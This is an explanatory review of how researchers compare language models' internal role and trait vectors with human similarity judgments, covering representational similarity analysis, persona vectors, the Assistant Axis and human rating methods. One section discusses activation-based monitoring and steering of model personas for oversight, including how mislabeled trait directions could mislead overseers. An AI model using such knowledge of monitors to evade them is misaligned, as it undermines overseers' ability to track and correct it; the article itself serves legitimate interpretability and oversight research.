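# Comparing language models' internal similarity among roles with human judgments

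## What is being compared, and why?

Most people would say that a nurse is more like a teacher than like a pirate. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play all three roles, and researchers can record the numbers it computes internally as it plays each one. They can then compare these numbers to see whether the model's nurse is closer to its teacher than to its pirate, matching human judgment.

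With a few hundred roles in place of three, the distances form something like a map of the characters a model can play. Asking people which roles, or which personality traits, they find alike gives a second map. Researchers compare the two partly to learn what models pick up from human writing. The comparison also has a practical purpose, because several groups want to supervise AI systems by watching which character a model is playing, and that may work better if the model's map roughly matches a person's.

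### What researchers record

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, which adjust the numbers based on the text so far. It uses the list at the last layer to compute how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba whose activations each hold 3,584 numbers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined three models in *The Assistant Axis*, including Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta with 80 layers.

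A single number out of the 3,584 seldom means anything a person could name. The content is in the pattern across all of them, and neuroscientists treat brain activity in much the same way. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) treats each neuron in a brain region as one coordinate, so a pattern of activity across the region is a point in a space. Two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, and three locate a point in a room. Distances and angles in a space of 3,584 dimensions follow the same arithmetic, though nobody can picture such a space.

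A developer can make a model play a nurse without retraining it, by putting the instruction in a system prompt, a block of text that the model processes before the user's first message. Everything the model writes afterwards, and its activations, depend partly on that text. Averaging the activations over many answers in the same role gives one list of numbers, called the role vector.

### Roles, traits and personas

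A role is a social position or character type that someone can ask a model to play, such as nurse, judge or pirate. Researchers' lists go well beyond occupations. Lu and colleagues' 275 roles include an oracle, a ghost and a hive.

A trait is a disposition that people ascribe to a person or character. Psychologists often write it as a scale between two poles, such as cowardly–brave, and Geng and colleagues compared several hundred such scales. Traits are supposed to last. In *The brain represents people as the mental states they habitually experience*, Thornton, Weaverdyck and Tamir (2019) contrast "smart", which usually implies a lasting quality, with "ashamed", which usually describes a passing state. People expect a nurse to be caring and patient, but roles and traits are distinct, since a cruel nurse is still a nurse.

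A persona is the character that a model expresses in a given response, whatever the prompt asked for. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *Personascope measuring how deeply LLMs adopt personas*, include the character's goals, beliefs and values in the persona, and distinguish it from the underlying model, which can produce many personas. Lu and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which the role and the persona differ. Their prompt told Gemma 2 27B, a model from Google, to act as a judge who follows legal precedent. The model introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI that emulates a judge, so its persona was closer to a helpful chatbot than to the judge it was told to play.

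A chatbot has a persona even when no prompt assigns it a role. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how this happens. In its first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text and, in doing so, to simulate all sorts of characters. Later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, concedes that even the people who shape this character do not fully know who it is. If the Assistant is one character among many, measuring which others it resembles is one way to find out. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues, a direction that runs from the average role towards the default persona, is based on this idea.

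Terms vary between papers, which can confuse readers. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona vectors" for directions that stand for behavioural traits. Each of these is a trait vector and does not represent a whole character.

### Comparing tables of differences

Measurements of a model and of people cannot be compared directly, because no number in the model corresponds to any particular answer on a questionnaire. The model represents a nurse as a list of 3,584 numbers, while an experimenter can measure a person's idea of a nurse only through a few ratings on a scale or a choice of the odd one out among three roles.

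Neuroscientists had already met this problem. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to test computer models against brain scans. Comparing activity patterns directly would have required them to work out which unit of the model matched which voxel, one of the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. The same difficulty arose in comparing scans with electrical recordings, one person's brain with another's, or a human brain with a monkey's. The paper proposed taking the same items in both systems, measuring how much each item differs from every other within each system, and then comparing the two tables of differences. This method, which drew on a long tradition of similarity analysis in psychology, was named representational similarity analysis, or RSA.

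As a made-up example, suppose people rate how different four roles are from one another on a scale from 0 to 10, and a researcher computes the distances between a model's vectors for the same roles.

| Pair of roles | People's rating of the difference | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| nurse and teacher | 2 | 0.11 |
| teacher and judge | 4 | 0.20 |
| nurse and judge | 5 | 0.24 |
| teacher and pirate | 8 | 0.40 |
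| judge and pirate | 8 | 0.22 |
| nurse and pirate | 9 | 0.41 |

The two columns can have different units because all that matters is whether pairs with a large value in one column also have a large value in the other. Mostly they do, but the judge and the pirate are the exception. People put these two far apart, while they are close together in the imaginary model, perhaps because both make speeches. RSA summarizes the match between the columns as a single correlation, and a researcher can go back to the table to see which pairs lowered it. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of roles, and 275 roles make 37,675 pairs.

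Researchers usually put the values in a square table called a dissimilarity matrix, with one row and one column for each item. The diagonal is all zeros because no item differs from itself, and each pair appears twice. A similarity matrix holds the same information, but higher values mean the items are more alike. *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience*, a page from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, includes a diagram with the matrix at the hub of a wheel. Anything that yields such a matrix can go on the rim, including a brain region, a computer model or a record of which items people confuse with one another.

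The method deliberately discards some information. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* draws an analogy with city planning, where one can compare the layout of Madison, Wisconsin, with that of São Paulo even though São Paulo is vastly larger. Similarly, enlarging or rotating a model's whole map of roles would leave its agreement with the human map unchanged. The drawback is that two systems can have matching tables and still compute them by quite different means.

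RSA's inventors demonstrated it on images of objects, but psychologists soon used it to study how the brain represents other people. In *Using the brain to map our understanding of 'person-space'*, Thornton describes an experiment in which volunteers in a scanner imagined 20 people they knew in six everyday settings, such as a beach or a doctor's waiting room. Theories of how people perceive one another predict how similar brain activity should be for each pair of people. If the brain sorts acquaintances by warmth and competence, then thinking about two cold, competent people should produce more similar activity than thinking about one of them and a warm, incompetent person.

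Thornton, Weaverdyck and Tamir later used the same logic to test whether the brain represents a person by their traits or as the sum of the mental states they habitually have. They scanned volunteers' brains while the volunteers thought about 60 famous people, and collected ratings of each celebrity's traits and of how often they experience various mental states. They made a table of similarities between the 60 people from each of the three kinds of data, so they could check whether the trait table or the mental-state table was closer to the brain-scan table.

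The brain-scanning design carries over almost unchanged when a language model replaces the brain. One difference is that a volunteer in the scanner thinks about a celebrity, whereas a model in a role-playing experiment speaks as a nurse, for example. The people who supply the human ratings also judge nurses as observers. The model's activations will therefore reflect what nurses talk about and how they talk, as well as anything the model has learned about what nurses are like. Experimenters have to find a way to separate the two.

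### Why an overseer might care

Persona-based oversight means monitoring, auditing or correcting a model by tracking which persona or traits its activations express. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* proposes using activations to complement the more familiar monitoring of a model's outputs, to catch personality drift in deployed models. Lu and colleagues suggest continuously measuring how far a model has moved from its default persona, and they built a correction that keeps its activations within their normal range. Herrmann and colleagues track trait directions and intervene on them while a model reasons.

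All such schemes rely on a person reading a label. Someone chose the word "caring", wrote prompts to bring out caring answers, averaged the activations and attached the word to the result. An overseer who later reads "caring" will assume that the model represents it as people would expect, as similar to "gentle" and "patient" and very different from "callous". The same goes for "villain". If some model instead represented "caring" as very similar to "flattering", the overseer would draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate reading. Correction would be riskier still, because pushing the model towards caring would also make it more flattering.

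Neighbouring roles matter most when a model takes on a character that nobody listed. Lu and colleagues say that even their 275 roles are probably incomplete. An overseer can place an unlisted character only by the labels nearest to it, so the inference depends on how accurately the map places roles. But if activity in some region reliably precedes harmful responses, an alarm for that region is useful whether or not the neighbouring roles make sense to anyone. The comparison with human judgment therefore seems to matter more for interpreting a monitor than for whether it goes off at the right time.

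### Readable, arranged, used

Three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence: that a model's activations contain information about nurses, that the model groups nurses as people do, and that this grouping explains its behaviour.

To find out whether role information is readable, researchers typically train a simple classifier on activations with known roles and test whether it identifies the right role for new ones. High accuracy does not show how the roles are arranged relative to each other because, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out, two groups of items can be distinguishable under many different geometries. A classifier could separate nurse, teacher and pirate perfectly even if the activations for nurse and pirate were close together and those for teacher were far away.

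RSA tests how roles are arranged relative to one another. A good match with people still requires the model's activations to differ between the relevant roles. If its activations for nurse and pirate were identical, its dissimilarity table would have a zero where the human table has a large number. The arrangement may also affect later processing. Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that when items cluster together in one brain region, other regions can easily group them and ignore their differences. Something similar could hold between the layers of a language model, which would be a reason to suspect that its arrangement of roles affects its behaviour.

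That argument only gives grounds for suspicion, though, because activations contain information that later layers may ignore. Nurses and teachers both talk about children, worry and looking after people, and that alone could bring their vectors together even if the model's decisions depended on something else. Geng and colleagues call their own comparison structural and not causal for this reason. To learn whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to intervene on it. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model writes and see whether its behaviour changes. Steering can work even with a direction whose neighbours would look odd to any human rater, so an overseer who only wants to change what a model does may not need a human-like map.

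## How is the similarity of roles inside a model measured?

A role vector averages activations over hundreds of answers because the activations from a single answer depend heavily on the question and on the answer's particular wording. Averaging cancels out most of this variation.

### From 1,200 answers to one vector

Several later studies reuse the procedure of Lu and colleagues, who used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to help write 275 roles, five system prompts for each role, and 240 questions that go to every role. For a programmer, for example, one prompt emphasizes an encyclopedic knowledge of programming languages and another a love of debugging. The questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", are meant to bring out differences in character. Five prompts and 240 questions make 1,200 answers per role. To capture the default persona, Lu and colleagues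 asked each model the same questions with no system prompt, and then again with four neutral ones such as "Respond as yourself".

Models do not always adopt the role they are given, so a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer from 0 to 3. A refusal scored 0. An answer scored 1 if the model declined to be the character but offered help anyway, 2 if it still called itself an AI but showed some attributes of the role, and 3 if it played the role fully. Lu and colleagues dropped the 0s and 1s. For each role, they made separate vectors from the 2s and the 3s, as long as the group contained at least ten answers. The robot, for example, can have a "somewhat robot" vector and a "fully robot" vector. The 275 roles therefore produced between 377 and 463 vectors, depending on the model.

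For every remaining answer, they averaged the activations at the model's middle layer over all the tokens of the answer, and then averaged the results over answers. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, apply the same recipe to deceptive and sycophantic characters and write it as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, the vector for a role r with n usable answers is

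v(r) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

where a₁ is the average activation over the tokens of the first answer, and so on. The last step is to take the average of all the role vectors, v̄, and subtract it from each of them:

c(r) = v(r) − v̄

Every role gets the same questions, so the questions should contribute roughly equally to each vector. Subtracting the average vector should therefore remove their contribution and leave the difference between the nurse and the average character on the list.

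### Traits as differences

A trait has an opposite, which allows a more direct method. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, summarize the recipe. Five system prompts push the model towards the trait and five matching ones hold it back. The model answers the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 answers. The trait vector is the difference between two averages:

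t = p̄ − q̄

where p̄ is the average activation over answers that express the trait and q̄ is the average over answers that do not.

Papers differ on what belongs in q̄. Izawa and colleagues describe the prompts used for it as neutral. Lu and colleagues prompted for the opposing behaviour for their own list of 240 traits, and Geng and colleagues subtracted one pole of a scale from the other. This choice probably changes what the vector contains. "Brave minus neutral" may include whatever separates any lively performance from a flat answer, while "brave minus cowardly" compares two performances.

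### From vectors to distances

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The length of u, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by both lengths keeps the result between −1 and 1. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, whatever their lengths. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so it runs from 0 to 2.

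Correlation distance is 1 minus the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine of two vectors after each has had its own average subtracted. When vectors have thousands of numbers, cosine and correlation can give nearly identical results. Geng and colleagues computed their table of trait similarities both ways, and the entries of the two tables correlated at more than 0.999999.

Whether the measure takes account of the cosine's sign matters much more. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.751 between its vectors for calm and dependable, and −0.714 between calm and careless. The cosine distances are 0.249 and 1.714, so calm is close to dependable and far from careless, as most people would expect. Herrmann and colleagues used 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine, which ignores the sign, because they wanted to know whether their traits corresponded to different directions at all. By that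 measure, calm is almost as close to careless (0.286) as to dependable (0.249). Ignoring the sign would be a poor basis for a comparison with human judgment, since people treat opposites as very different.

Straight-line distance is another option, but *PersonaManifold* (2026) gives some reason to avoid it. In its tests, a distance that accounted for personas varying more in some directions than in others did substantially better. For fictional characters and rare combinations of traits, measuring along a path through neighbouring personas, rather than straight across empty space, also helped. If persona space does curve like this, a table of cosines might also misjudge some of the more distant pairs.

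### The direction all roles share

Cosines are very misleading when all the vectors share a large component. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the role vectors were (10, 1) for the nurse, (10, 2) for the teacher and (10, −3) for the pirate. The cosine is 0.995 between nurse and teacher and 0.924 between nurse and pirate, so all three roles look nearly identical. Subtracting the average of the three vectors, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, −3). The cosine is then 1 between nurse and teacher and −1 between nurse and pirate.

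*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) broke down the cosine between pairs of tokens by dimension in real activations and found that a handful of "rogue" dimensions dominated it. The remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average role vector, and Lu and colleagues use it.

The contrast method for traits already handles much of this, because the subtraction removes anything that both sets of answers share. Geng and colleagues found that the average of their 385 trait vectors was only 6.8% as long as a typical one, and that the average cosine between two traits was 0.003. The order of the poles is arbitrary, which weakens this evidence a little. Turning warm–cold into cold–warm flips the vector, and a set of vectors with random signs would average out to almost nothing even if they all lay along a single line. But removing the average also lowered the correlation with human ratings by less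 than 0.001.

A drawback of centring is that every similarity then depends on which other roles are on the list. If a researcher added fifty sailors, the average would move towards the pirate, and the pirate would look less distinctive. The choice of roles can also determine the main difference found among them. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, used 75 roles ranging from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. The main direction ran from individuals to institutions, and its cosine with the Assistant Axis was only 0.23 to 0.35.

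### What the map looks like

Lu and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on their centred role vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Four of these directions, called components, explain 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. If roles differed in hundreds of unrelated ways, it would take hundreds of components to describe them.

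The first component runs from fantastical characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default persona is 0.03 from the consultant's end. On each of the next nine components, it is somewhere in the middle.

Two models have different coordinates, so their components can't be compared directly. Lu and colleagues compared how the same roles line up along each component, which is similar to RSA. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. The second component ran from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager in both Qwen and Llama, and the two correlated at 0.89. Gemma's ran from chefs and bartenders to theorists, and its correlation with the other two was below 0.61. For the third component, Qwen and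 Llama correlated at only 0.56, and neither had much in common with Gemma. The results for traits were similar, with a first component that ran from calm and conscientious to flippant and bitter.

Much of the difference between two roles in these models is therefore how closely each resembles a helpful assistant. People comparing a nurse with a pirate have no particular reason to think about chatbots, but they would probably recognize the accompanying contrast between fantastical creatures and office professions, so the first component need not reduce agreement with human judgments. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest, so Lu and colleagues recommend computing the Assistant Axis directly, by subtracting the average of the fully played roles from the default persona. At the middle layer of their three main models,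 this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component.

The persona components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across 18,777 ordinary chatbot answers. Lu and colleagues think the rest has to do with the content and syntax of the answers.

To test whether training a model to be an assistant creates this arrangement, Lu and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model that has only learned to predict text and a version trained to follow instructions. They ran the base model on answers that the instruction-trained version had written, and repeated the analysis. The top three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the originals. Vectors for the same role had a cosine above 0.99 in the two models, but this is weaker evidence if the comparison used uncentred vectors, because a large shared direction would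 raise the cosine for almost any two roles. The components are better evidence, and they suggest that learning to predict text already produces most of the arrangement, at least when the model reads a role. Since the base model did not write the answers, the test leaves open whether it would play the roles in the same way.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) includes a useful control for this kind of work. It tests steering on five saved versions of OLMo-3, an open model, using vectors for four traits. The trait vectors changed the model's behaviour three to ten times as much as random vectors of the same length or vectors built from the same answers with the labels shuffled. So the averaging extracts something specific to the trait, and the model is not simply reacting to any disturbance.

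### Which layer?

Lu and colleagues used the middle layer, but results from other studies favour later ones. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025), Cintas, Rateike and colleagues found large differences between personas only in the final third of three models' layers. Izawa and colleagues found that the direction of trait vectors changed sharply at layer 20 in Qwen 2.5-7B and at layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B, and hardly changed after that. In Geng and colleagues' study, agreement with human ratings also peaked at layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B, whichever way they prompted the model.

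These results conflict less than they seem to, because Cintas and colleagues measured how far apart personas are, while RSA depends on which pairs are closer than others. That ordering may be fairly steady across layers. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) compared the order of personas along each of the three leading components at different layers of two small models, and found average rank correlations of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.70.

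A researcher could still try every layer and report the one whose similarities best match human judgments. Qin and colleagues avoided this in their two larger models by choosing the layer in advance, at about the same relative depth as in the smaller models.

### Which tokens, and is the model playing the role?

Researchers commonly average activations over the model's whole answer, but Cintas and colleagues used only the activation at the last token. They gave models short statements that a person with a certain outlook, such as a utilitarian or a conservative, might make. The models only read these statements and never had to act as the persona. Mahadik and Skapars report early signs that the last token, or a learned weighting of tokens, can work better than a plain average for detecting harmful behaviour in new datasets, though they have not compared the options systematically.

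An average over the whole answer also reflects what the character talks about, such as patients or ships. Qin and colleagues tested how much this matters for their scale of social roles. They gave the model a role prompt and then made it process an answer it had written earlier in its default persona, so the words were the same for every role. The order of the roles along the scale barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.93 in Qwen3-8B and 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that the activations hold information about the role as well as its vocabulary. However, the test covered one broad dimension, and finer distinctions, such as between a nurse and a midwife, may depend more on wording.

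Reading the activations while the model processes the words that name the role would take much less computation than having it answer in that role. Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches in Qwen3-8B. The axis they computed from the role prompt had a cosine of only 0.16 with the axis from the answers, yet both put the roles in much the same order. The model seems to hold similar information in different directions at the two positions. RSA still works in this case because it compares distances within each position, but a monitor that looks for one fixed direction would have to use the position from which its vector was extracted.

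### Whole layer or single head?

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe two parts of a layer. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens through many separate units called heads. The second then processes each token's vector on its own. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. Researchers usually take role vectors from this total, so the vectors include whatever the earlier layers have added, including information about facts and grammar.

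Izawa and colleagues found that three attention heads in layer 20 of Qwen 2.5-7B, and three in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B, contributed by far the most to the persona for all six of the characters and traits they tried. Steering only these heads changed the persona while damaging the text less than steering the whole layer did.

A similarity table built from those heads might differ from one built from the residual stream. The paper calls them "Style Modulation Heads" because they mostly affect how the model writes and have little effect on factual content. On style alone, a judge might well be close to a professor. The residual stream also contains information about what the two know and talk about, which is part of what people consider when they compare professions.

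### Roles a model declines to play

Safety training makes some roles harder to measure. A model that refuses to play a torturer produces few usable answers, and Lu and colleagues require only ten, so one role's vector may be based on 1,200 answers and another's on ten. The smaller sample is noisier and probably unrepresentative. If the model stays in character only for harmless questions, the vector describes a torturer discussing friendship and hobbies. The effects of the questions also no longer cancel out when roles are compared, because the torturer's average covers a different set of questions from the nurse's. If a model at most "somewhat" plays a role, the vector also reflects much of the assistant's usual character, so the role will look tamer than it should.

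In the worst case, the model writes no examples to average. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract a vector for "evil" from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but it refused to write a single evil example. They instead extracted the vector from a retrained variant of the model and transferred it to the original.

Geng and colleagues also failed to elicit the harmful end of some scales when they prompted with the trait alone. They had more success when they asked the model to be a fictional character known for the trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for cunning, but the resulting vector may also capture the character's other traits. These gaps are a particular problem for oversight because the roles that are hardest to sample are often the ones an overseer most wants to locate.

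### How stable is the result?

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen 3 32B in English and 30 other languages. They used a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions, translated by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In English, the smaller sample made almost no difference to the axis. It had a cosine of 0.964 with the published axis, and the axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other.

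Changing the language made a large difference. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Noise cannot account for this. Two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, and if the English and Swahili axes were identical, noise would still leave them with a cosine of about 0.93 (√(0.969 × 0.886)).

Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes further from the English one. Filtering the answers could have caused some of this, because the judge model accepted 82% of them as fully in role in languages with plenty of text and 38% in those with little. Yoo and colleagues recomputed every axis without the filter, and the pattern was just as strong. It also held at every layer. Models split text in rarer languages into more, smaller tokens, which explained part of the difference in direction but not all of it.

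Chinese did not fit the pattern. Its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one, even though the web has a great deal of Chinese text and Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company. Nobody checked the translations by hand, so some of the variation between languages may come from slight differences in the translated role descriptions. Even so, a role map made in English is probably a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in Swahili.

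All these figures concern a single direction, which contrasts the average of 30 roles with the default persona. RSA uses the distances between individual roles, which are probably less stable because each depends on only two vectors. Geng and colleagues' data give some idea of the noise in trait vectors. They built up to five vectors per trait, each from a different pair of fictional characters at opposite ends of the scale. Two vectors for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595, against 0.003 for vectors of different traits. When they compared one vector with the average of the other four, the median rose to 0.747. Much of a vector built from a single pair is therefore specific to those characters rather than to the trait, and averaging over more pairs removes some of this noise.

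## How do researchers measure which roles people find alike?

The comparison also needs a human similarity score for every pair of roles. Researchers can ask people how alike two roles are, or ask about one role at a time and compute the similarities from the answers. These approaches can give quite different scores for the same roles, so how human-like a model looks depends partly on how a study questioned people.

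### Comparing roles directly

The most obvious method is to show people two items and ask how similar they are. Koch (2016), in *Good is generally more alike than bad in the information ecology*, applied this method to social groups. First, 213 people in the United States named groups that make up society. Koch kept the 80 groups that more than a tenth of them mentioned, including teachers, lawyers, goths and rednecks. Another 843 people rated the similarity of pairs of these groups on a nine-point scale. Eighty groups make 3,160 pairs, far too many for one person to rate, so each participant rated 80 random pairs. Each pair received about 21 ratings on average.

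Twenty roles make only 190 pairs, but covering every pair among Lu and colleagues' 275 roles would take nearly 10,000 raters at Koch's rate. Koch also suspects that people get bored and stop paying attention, and that seeing groups two at a time encourages them to switch criteria. They might judge one pair by politics and the next by wealth, which adds noise to the table.

Researchers can also show people three roles and ask which is the odd one out, so that nobody has to decide what a 6 out of 9 means. The answer depends on which feature people have in mind. Koch gives the example of lawyers, nurses and maids. By warmth, the nurse is the odd one out, because people tend to see lawyers and maids as cold. By competence it is the maid, and by gender the lawyer. The third role also affects which features stand out. People may pair a nurse with a maid when the third role is a lawyer, but if it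 is a doctor, most would probably pair the nurse with the doctor. A choice among three also doesn't show how large a difference is, and people have to choose even if all three roles seem equally different. Twenty roles form 1,140 possible trios and 275 form over three million, so with a long list researchers can only ask about a sample and estimate the rest.

Arranging items on a screen is much faster. Koch had 131 people drag the names of 40 groups each around a computer screen, putting similar groups close together. Each arrangement gave distances for all 780 pairs of those 40 groups, so every pair received about 32 judgments from less than a sixth as many people as before. At about 21 judgments per pair, 275 roles would take roughly 1,000 people. The main drawback is that a flat screen can place three roles equally far apart, but not four, so a person who wants to separate roles by power,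 politics and warmth can't fully show all three differences. Averaging over many people may recover some of the lost information if different people leave out different distinctions.

| Method | Judgments needed for n roles | 20 roles | 275 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 190 | 37,675 |
| Odd one out of every three | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 1,140 | 3,428,425 |
| Arranging on a screen | n placements | 20 | 275 |
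| Rating each role on three scales | 3n | 60 | 825 |

These figures are for a single complete set of judgments, and researchers need several sets to average out differences between people.

### Rating one role at a time

In the indirect method, shown in the last row of the table, people rate each role on several scales. The researcher then treats each role's average ratings as coordinates and computes the distances between roles. Crowd-sourced ratings of fictional characters can be used the same way.

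Affect control theory, a sociological theory of how feelings about people guide social behaviour, has produced some of the largest collections of such ratings. *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Neural Dialogue Systems using Affect Control Theory* (Asghar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2020) describes the theory's three dimensions. Evaluation runs from bad and awful to good and nice, potency from weak and little to strong and big, and activity from calm and passive to exciting and active. Researchers have collected average ratings for a few thousand words, on scales that conventionally run from −4.3 to 4.3.

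A tutor has the profile (1.5, 1.4, −0.2) and a student (1.5, 0.3, 0.7). The distance between them is the square root of the summed squared differences:

d = √((1.5 − 1.5)² + (1.4 − 0.3)² + (−0.2 − 0.7)²) = √(0 + 1.21 + 0.81) ≈ 1.42

People find the student and the tutor equally nice, but they see the tutor as more powerful and the student as livelier. A direct rating of the pair would not show why they differ. However, the numbers are only approximate. In another example, Asghar and colleagues give the student's profile as (1.8, 0.7, 1.2). The distance between the two student profiles is 0.71, half the distance between student and tutor.

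A bigger problem is that the researcher chooses the scales. Koch compares this to asking people to rate cars only on their top speed and number of airbags. The ratings would produce a two-dimensional map, but it wouldn't show whether drivers care about either feature.

The number of scales on each topic also affects the measured distance between roles. Koch started with 24 scales and kept 16, which fell into three clusters: six about power and status, four about conservative or progressive beliefs, and six about warmth. In a distance computed from all 16, warmth would count for about one and a half times as much as beliefs because more scales measure it. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging the scales within each cluster first, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each cluster.

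### Which differences people go by

Psychologists have tried to find a few dimensions that account for most of the similarities people see. In an early study, Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan (1968) asked people which personality traits tend to go together in the same person, and used the answers to draw a map of the traits. Koch describes the map's two dimensions as good–bad and hard–soft. Other psychologists describe them as social goodness, which covers traits such as warm and sociable, and intellectual goodness, which covers traits such as intelligent and industrious. These descriptions are compatible because you can draw different axes on the same map without moving the points. The choice of axes doesn't affect RSA.

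The stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002, has similar dimensions for social groups. It holds that people first ask whether a group means well (warmth) and then whether it can act on its intentions (competence). Koch objected that participants in most of the supporting studies could rate groups only on scales related to warmth and competence, so no other dimension could have emerged.

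Koch and four colleagues therefore began with similarity judgments and looked for the dimensions afterwards. They used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances match the judgments as closely as possible. Then they checked which separately collected ratings varied steadily across the map in some direction. For the 80 American groups, the correlation was 0.90 for conservative–progressive beliefs, 0.72 for agency (power, wealth and status), and only 0.23 for communion, their term for warmth. But groups near the middle of the map, neither rich nor poor and neither very traditional nor very modern, seemed warmer. They called this the agency–beliefs–communion model. The map's two dimensions captured only 73% of the variation in the similarity ratings.

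Power or ability matters in both models, although agency and competence are not quite the same. Koch points out that a janitor may be very skilled and still have little status. The models' supporters disagreed about whether people spontaneously use warmth to tell groups apart, and whether beliefs are a basic dimension. Supporters of both models then investigated the dispute together. *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*, by Koch, Imhoff and colleagues, traced much of it to averaging.

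People disagree about which groups are warm. If one person rates men 0 and women 100 for warmth, and another does the reverse, both groups average 50 and the difference disappears. In one experiment, 199 people arranged 30 groups on a screen and then rated them. When Koch and colleagues averaged everyone's data before analysing it, the groups' positions correlated at 0.97 with beliefs, 0.89 with agency and 0.59 with warmth. When they compared each person's arrangement with that person's own ratings, and only then averaged the results, the correlations were 0.54, 0.49 and 0.46. All three probably fell because individual data are noisier, but the correlation for warmth was now close to the other two. Each side conceded that people spontaneously use the other's dimension.

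Two or three dimensions may still be too few. *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, a more recent review, lists six. It splits warmth into morality and friendliness, splits competence into ability and assertiveness, and adds status and beliefs.

The dimensions also depend on which items people compare. Koch discusses a study whose pictures included punks, hippies, typical women and senior citizens. Two of its main dimensions were conventional–alternative and old–young, as one would expect from those pictures. Lists of roles for language models contain ghosts and oracles as well as nurses, so people sorting them might well first separate humans from everything else. Findings about social groups are therefore only a rough guide to how people would sort such roles.

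Koch also reports that, across thousands of words and pictures, people found good things more similar to one another than bad things. Koch explains that there are more ways to be bad than good. For example, a meal can be too hot or too cold, but a good one has to be close to the right temperature. If the pattern holds for roles, people will judge kind roles to be more alike than villainous ones.

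### Strangers and celebrities

The traits people use to judge similarity also depend on how much they know about someone. *Exploring the Representational Structure of Trait Knowledge Using Perceived Similarity Judgments* (Kim, Young and Anzellotti, 2022) tested how well each of 13 traits predicted people's overall judgments of similarity. Most of the traits came from four theories of how people perceive one another. Thornton had found that these theories did about equally well at predicting brain activity when people thought about celebrities, so the brain data gave little reason to prefer one.

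One study asked participants to judge 60 famous people and 300 strangers. Each stranger was described by a single action, such as volunteering at a soup kitchen or losing their temper at a barista. Some participants each rated individuals on one trait. Others judged how similar two people were overall, for 900 pairs of strangers and 900 pairs of famous people. If a trait matters to the overall impression, pairs who are far apart on it should also seem dissimilar.

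The 13 traits together explained 80% of the variation in similarity between strangers, but only 39% between celebrities. The most useful single traits for strangers were agreeableness, conscientiousness, attractiveness, warmth and trustworthiness. For celebrities they were dominance, intelligence, experience (the capacity to feel), conscientiousness and competence. Warmth alone explained 75% of the variation for strangers and 2% for celebrities.

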